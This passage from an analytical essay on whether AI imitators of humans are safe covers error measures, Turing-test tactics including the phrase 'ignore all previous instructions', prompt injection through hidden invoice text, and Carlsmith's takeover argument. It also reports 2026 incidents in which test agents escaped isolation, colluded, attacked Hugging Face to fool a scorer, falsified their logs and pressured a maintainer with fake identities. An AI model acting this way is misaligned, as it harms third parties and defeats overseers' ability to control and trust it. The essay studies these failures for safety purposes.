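The same correction changes the assessment of the imitator that approved only fraudulent requests. It agreed with the clerk on 80% of requests. Since each of them approved 10% and refused 90%, they would agree by chance on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82%. Their κ is therefore −0.02/0.18, or about −0.11, so the imitator agreed with the clerk slightly less often than if it had approved requests at random at her usual rate.

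Error consistency considers only whether each answer was right, so it counts a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that calls the same cat a clock as agreeing. It also can't be used on meaningless inputs, because they have no right answer. For those, researchers have to compare how often people and the imitator give each answer.

### Sentences on which two models disagree

For language, *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) describes a way to use people's time efficiently. People judge which of two sentences is more probable, using pairs for which two language models give strongly conflicting answers. Some pairs come from existing text, and others come from altering natural sentences step by step until the models' answers conflict.

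If two models agree on 98 of 100 ordinary pairs, only human judgements about the other two can show which model matches people better. If the models disagree about every pair, every judgement is evidence against one of them. The study found that such pairs can distinguish models that otherwise seem to match people equally well. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator similarly consults the demonstrator when its plausible models disagree.

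These judgements are only indirect evidence of how people would respond. A person may recognise that one strange sentence is likelier than another without indicating how they would reply to either. To test an imitator's responses, researchers would have to find messages that two models answer differently, send the same messages to people, and compare the replies.

### What gave machines away in conversation

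In a Turing test, an interrogator tries to tell a person from a machine by exchanging text messages. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, let each interrogator talk to a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes. Interrogators could therefore send both the same strange message and compare the answers. With only one partner, they would have had to imagine what a person would say.

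The study covered 1,023 games with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Interrogators correctly identified the human in 53% of the games. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture, they took it for the human 73% of the time. The rate was 36% without that persona, and 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. The few who said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", were right most often. Questions about the weather or human experiences tended to work worst.

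This fits the idea that imitation is weakest on unfamiliar inputs, but the evidence is only suggestive. Interrogators chose their own tactics, so those who thought of strange messages may already have been better judges. A language model sorted the conversations by tactic, and the ranking combines results for very different machines. The persona instructions also told the models to make an educated guess when asked about the weather, which may partly explain why that question failed. The modern systems were not pure imitators, so a command that exposed them might not expose a pure imitator.

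An impression that a reply "sounds human" is weak evidence that a person would have sent it, because people often misjudge real humans. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that real people passed as human in only 66% of games. Interrogators based their decisions mainly on style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). In the 2025 study, some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

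### When people behave badly too

Knowing exactly what people would do doesn't make it safe to copy them. One participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* thought people were fairly harmless only while they had little power over others, and expected a group of imitators with ever more computing power to become a clique hostile to real humans. Another asked what an imitator would do if it saw strong evidence that it was an imitation, since a person might panic. The proposer replied that an accurate imitator would start to suspect this whenever a person would, but he doubted that imitators of well-adjusted people would end up killing everyone, however strange things got. He also thought operators could control them with rewards and punishments. The critic worried that so much power might corrupt the operators.

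None of them offered data, but smaller failures are easy to imagine. Suppose someone tells the clerk that her family will be hurt unless she approves a forged invoice. She might well approve it, and a faithful imitator would do the same. Threatening a real clerk takes effort and risks prison, so it hardly ever happens. Typing the same threat to an imitator involves almost no effort or risk, and an attacker can try a thousand versions in an afternoon. The imitator could match the clerk in every situation and still approve far more forged invoices than she would, because it faces extreme situations far more often.

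More human data would help only if it showed people behaving well. Developers could train clerks to report threats, record them doing so, and train the imitator on the records. But nobody can ethically threaten clerks' real families, so the records would come from drills. A clerk who knows that her family is safe may refuse calmly, and her answer would reveal little about what she would do under a real threat.

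## Which sense matters for which danger?

An imitator that responds exactly as the clerk does can still lose more money than she does, because attackers will threaten it more often. Let p(x) be the share of an imitator's inputs that are x, and let π be its policy. With h(x, y) again standing for the harm that output y does after input x, the expected harm per input is

E[harm] = Σ_x Σ_y p(x) · π(y|x) · h(x, y).

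A limit on outputs removes some values of y from this sum, which caps the harm a single act can do. The responses π(y|x) determine how often harmful acts occur and which inputs lead to them. The shares p(x) depend on who chooses the inputs, which could be ordinary customers, an attacker, or the system itself if it searches through many options before it acts.

### An assistant that pays invoices

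Suppose an assistant in a payments office reads a million messages a day. On average, one of them contains an odd combination of words that leads the assistant, half the time, to pay $10,000 into the wrong account. The expected loss is

1,000,000 × (1/1,000,000) × 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 a day.

Then an attacker discovers the combination and sends 1,000 messages that contain it. Each has an expected cost of $5,000, so they add $5 million to the day's expected losses. The assistant has not changed, and clerks approve payments of $10,000 all the time. But if a clerk would pay in response to fewer than one in a million such messages, her expected loss would be under a cent on an ordinary day and at most about $10 on the day of the attack.

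The office can work on any of the three factors:

| Measure | Factor it changes | Loss on an ordinary day | Loss on the day of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $5,000 | $5,005,000 |
| Cap every payment at $1,000 | h | $500 | $500,500 |
| Train the assistant to pay on such messages only once in 2,000 times | π | $5 | $5,005 |
| Block 99% of the attacker's messages | p | $5,000 | $55,000 |

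Restricting the assistant to outputs humans produce would not change the losses in the first row. The $1,000 cap also limits outputs, but the office has to impose it because clerks regularly pay more than that.

Tests on ordinary messages would probably miss the problem, because a random sample of 100,000 messages has only about a 5% chance of producing a wrong payment. Each of the attacker's messages costs the office $5,000, compared with half a cent for the average message.

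### Requests for dangerous information

People who want weapon instructions choose what they ask, so it offers little protection that few requests would succeed. An imitator that gives only human outputs can't provide instructions that nobody could write, however cleverly someone asks. But it could provide instructions that specialists already know, so safety there depends on it refusing when those specialists would.

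Refusal is the weaker protection because an attacker can try again. If an imitator refuses 99.9% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. One success may be enough, since the attacker can keep and copy the text. Developers should therefore pay more attention to the chance that at least one attempt succeeds than to the average number of successes.

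A virologist who gave in to one such request in a thousand would still be safer than a faithful imitator of her, because by the tenth request she would recognise the stranger and might call the police. If the attacker opens a new conversation each time, the imitator has no record of the earlier requests, so it responds to each one as she would to a first request. Developers can narrow this gap by tracking users across conversations.

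### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An AI agent acts through tools such as an email account or a web browser. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in text it will read, a technique called prompt injection. A supplier's invoice might contain instructions in very pale type to send the office's customer list to an outside address. The software developer whose LinkedIn profile got a recruiter's system to call him "My Lord" used the same technique.

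Suppose an imitator of an office clerk reads an invoice containing hidden instructions to email someone a list. Limiting the imitator to outputs a human would produce gives almost no protection, because office workers attach lists to emails every day. The safety argument has to be that a clerk would not follow instructions in an invoice and that the imitator has learned to respond as she would. Her records may contain few examples to learn from, since people have little reason to hide instructions for software in an invoice meant for a person. Clerks also sometimes fall for fraudulent emails, and a faithful imitator would fall for them at the same rate.

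*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research nonprofit FAR AI, describes how badly a strong system can do when an opponent chooses its inputs. Researchers trained a program to play against KataGo, a system that plays the board game Go, with less than 14% of the computing that KataGo's own training took. Their program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. KataGo was not an imitator, and a bad move in Go harms nobody. But the result shows that an attacker can beat a generally stronger system by finding situations in which that system responds badly.

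Operators can limit the damage by restricting the agent's tools. An agent that cannot email attachments outside the company cannot leak the customer list that way, whatever it reads.

### An attempt to seize power that nobody requested

When the danger is that a system takes power, there may be no attacker. The relevant p(x) is how often a system is in a position to take power. In Cohen and Hutter's argument, a limit on outputs protects us until a system gains total control, and a limit on responses has to protect us afterwards. Even small probabilities matter because the harm is so great. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

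Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems built with current methods would be far too alien to be safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs their reasoning in three steps: current training produces systems with a tangle of strange drives, the world that would best satisfy those drives is worthless by human standards, and a superintelligent system could take over and create that world.

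Carlsmith finds the strange drives plausible but thinks the conclusion does not follow. Strange drives mean that a system will behave oddly on *some* inputs. To cause a catastrophe, it must behave oddly on inputs that it actually receives and that give it a real chance to escape human control. The odd behaviour must also be power-seeking, since a system that started talking nonsense at the crucial moment would do much less damage. In the formula, π(y|x) can be strange for many inputs and add little harm if p(x) or h(x, y) is small enough there.

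He compares such systems to image classifiers, which make mistakes people would not make when pictures are altered, but still recognise most new pictures well enough to be useful. He also imagines two AI systems, one guided by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. The second system can be just as safe as the first if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations that arise. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about far-fetched cases and both be trustworthy in practice.

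A slightly wrong concept matters more when a system tries to maximise it. Someone with a slightly wrong idea of a cat can still recognise most cats, but if they tried to make the most catlike picture possible, the result might be very strange. Carlsmith wants AI systems to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, which he thinks is more like recognising cats. He has seen no good argument that slightly wrong criteria for rejecting such actions would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power.

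An audience member at Carlsmith's talk in December 2025 objected that the comparison with classifiers leaves out search. A classifier responds only to the picture it is given, but a more capable AI might search a huge number of possible actions and could easily find the rare cases where a learned concept goes wrong. The questioner added that even two people with very similar values might disagree badly about the strange options that a hard enough search would find.

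A simple calculation shows why the objection is strong. Suppose an agent's safeguards wrongly accept one dangerous plan in a million. If the agent considers one dangerous plan, the safeguards will almost certainly reject it. If it considers ten million, the safeguards will accept about ten, and the agent will choose one of those if dangerous plans serve its goal best. The agent's search has made rare inputs common, as the attacker did in the payments office.

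Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry, but answered that an AI could treat a rule against such behaviour as a filter. An honest person, for example, refuses to lie, even if telling the truth now will lead her to tell five lies later. She does not look for the most honest thing she could say. He accepted that an AI with a long-term goal might look for a harmful plan that its filter missed, so the filter would have to block enough of the similar plans too. He was not convinced that this would be very hard.

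In the example of the ten million plans, the agent already filters plans through its safeguards, but it still goes wrong because its goal makes it look for plans that get through. Carlsmith's answer is therefore more reassuring for systems that search little. A pure imitator that samples one action at a time searches only about as hard as the people it copies. A program that sampled thousands of actions from the same imitator and kept the one with the best predicted result would lose much of this advantage, even if a person might have taken each of those actions.

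Carlsmith still calls the prospect of alien AI systems "extremely scary". He hopes developers can first work with systems of intermediate ability, whose options people can restrict, and use those systems to help find something safer. He was discussing AI systems in general, not pure imitators.

### Does training reward departures from human behaviour?

A system is more likely to find a dangerous weakness if its training rewards it for doing so. Many plans for safe AI use a helper model to train or check the main one. FAR AI's article rated the risk that the main model would exploit the helper's mistakes:

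| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Oversight with AI assistance, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation strengthened by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |

A reinforcement learner can earn more reward by fooling the model that scores it, whereas training by imitation rewards only a closer match with the human records. The nearest equivalent to cheating is overfitting those records, which *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* treats as fairly harmless. The remaining risk it identifies is that the system might develop goals of its own.

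These were subjective ratings from 2023, and they covered only a system's exploitation of its helper, not outsiders' exploitation of the system. Outsiders may have a strong incentive to exploit an imitator even if the imitator has none to exploit its helper. The best guess in the same article was that a moderately well-resourced attacker could exploit every machine-learning system of the time that did anything non-trivial.

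The low incentive also depends on the records being fixed, so that nothing the imitator does can change them. If developers instead rewarded a system for matching what a live person did next, it could improve its score by making that person easier to predict, such as by steering her into a routine.

Further training can also make an imitator harder to predict. Normally, someone who knows the human records well can forecast a good imitator's behaviour, at least roughly. If 1% of a debt collector's letters contain threats, about 1% of the imitator's should too. Developers might then reward the imitator for a feature it fully controls, such as stating the payment due date. With the usual KL penalty and a strong enough reward, the imitator's letters will be close to a sample of the human letters that stated the date, so the operator can still use the old records to predict how many contain threats.

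The forecast can fail badly if the reward depends on something the imitator only partly controls, such as whether the customer pays. Suppose that 60% of the polite letters lead to payment, compared with 95% of the threatening ones. Among all the human letters that led to payment, only about 1.6% contained threats, so the operator might expect a similar share after training. But the policy that maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence is

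π(y) ∝ π_B(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π_B is the original imitator and r(y) is the chance that letter y leads to payment. With β = 0.05, the ratio of threatening to polite letters becomes

(0.01/0.99) × exp[(0.95 − 0.60)/0.05] ≈ 11,

which means that about 92% of the letters contain threats. A human collector might have sent any one of these letters to the same customer. Only their frequency is outside the human range.

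The second sense, human outputs given where no human would give them, matters for attempts to seize power because people want AI systems to achieve results that depend on the outside world, such as higher profits. If coercion makes those results more certain, rewarding a system for them may turn a tactic that humans rarely use into one the system uses routinely.

### Many copies that fail together

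A company may run thousands of copies of one imitator. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a wrong payment today. The expected number of wrong payments is one, whether or not the copies fail independently. If they fail independently, the chance of ten or more wrong payments is about one in nine million. If they all respond in the same way to the same news or software update, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that all 1,000 make a wrong payment at once.

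The expected-harm formula adds up the harm from separate acts, so it leaves out this difference unless h includes their combined effect. For example, a bank that could absorb the losses from ten wrong payments might not survive a thousand.

Shared mistakes also weaken checks. If two clerks each miss one forged invoice in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one forgery in 10,000. A second copy of an imitator adds no protection if it misses exactly the same forgeries as the first. People's mistakes overlap too, but in Geirhos and colleagues' picture tests, two very different networks shared far more of their errors than pairs of people did.

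The safety argument here depends on the responses of the whole group. One clerk might well make a particular wrong payment on a bad day, but 1,000 clerks would hardly ever all make it at once. Copies of an imitator would keep this protection only if they varied as people do, for example by each imitating a different person. At low temperature, copies of a single imitator vary even less than usual. A limit on outputs would help only if it treated the actions of all the copies as one output.

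### Agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during two sets of cybersecurity tests. These agents were not pure imitators, so their behaviour may come largely from reinforcement learning. But the incidents show how ordinary acts can become dangerous in unusual circumstances.

In the first, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve hidden data. METR, an evaluation organisation, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and that around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have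 been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

The agents used login credentials they had found online, gained control of Hugging Face's computers and spread through its systems. Some also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. Human intruders do all of this. A limit on outputs would have stopped the attack only if it had covered the speed and scale of the whole operation.

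These acts were odd because they happened in the middle of a test. The instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified flaw. People cheat in exams, but very few would break into another company to find out how the examiner marks the papers. METR reports that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers. This response would be outside the human range for a professional security tester, but perhaps not if the reference group includes criminal hackers.

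The circumstances were also unusual. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task and a strong reason to cheat. Some agents could keep trying for days. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, with the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work turned off for the test. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.

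With so many agents, a reaction that only one in 10,000 has is likely to occur somewhere. One agent reacted by posting a request for help on what became the main message board, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Agents that arrived later therefore received requests and assignments from other agents, which they may have taken for instructions. This resembles prompt injection without an outside attacker. p(x) changes when agents can write to one another, so testing each agent separately may miss the inputs that matter most. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain their behaviour without imitation.

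The attack is also evidence about the danger of many copies failing together. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. These agents had already broken out of their isolation, so the figure doesn't cover all the agents OpenAI ran. Even so, the high share counts against Carlsmith's hope that if some copies of an AI go rogue, people can rely on the vast majority of the others to help stop them.

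METR had a related problem when it used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' records. The copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One failed to say clearly that an agent's attempt to slip harmful code into a private project was malicious. A second copy, asked to review the same episode, suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the attempt was. METR found no specific evidence that either copy had deliberately played down the deception.

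Other parts of the account fit Carlsmith's view better. He had observed in 2025 that AI systems that misbehaved usually did so for goals people could understand, such as finishing a task, and not for some alien long-term purpose. Getting a high score on a test is such a goal. But METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The second incident took place at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) between 25 and 28 July. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, across ten of the attempts. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

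*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. Humans had used similar tactics before. In 2024, a software engineer discovered a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. A contributor had added it after several apparently fake accounts pressed the tool's maintainer to accept more help. The agents' behaviour was new only in that AI agents were doing this during a test, without anyone having asked them to, although Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the AI Security Institute as finding "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours".

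AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive. Its *Incident Report* says it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what they can do. The legal news service Out-Law reports that the agents also received no explicit list of what they must not do online. A human tester would probably not need to be told that attacking strangers was forbidden, so the missing instruction helps explain the behaviour but doesn't make it a normal human response.

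Ten attempts out of 122 is about 8%, far above any threshold for negligible risk. The rate could be much lower for an assistant that pays invoices with its safeguards on and no access to the open internet. The 8% figure is more relevant to deliberate misuse, because an attacker who could switch off a model's safeguards and give it internet access would have good reason to do so.
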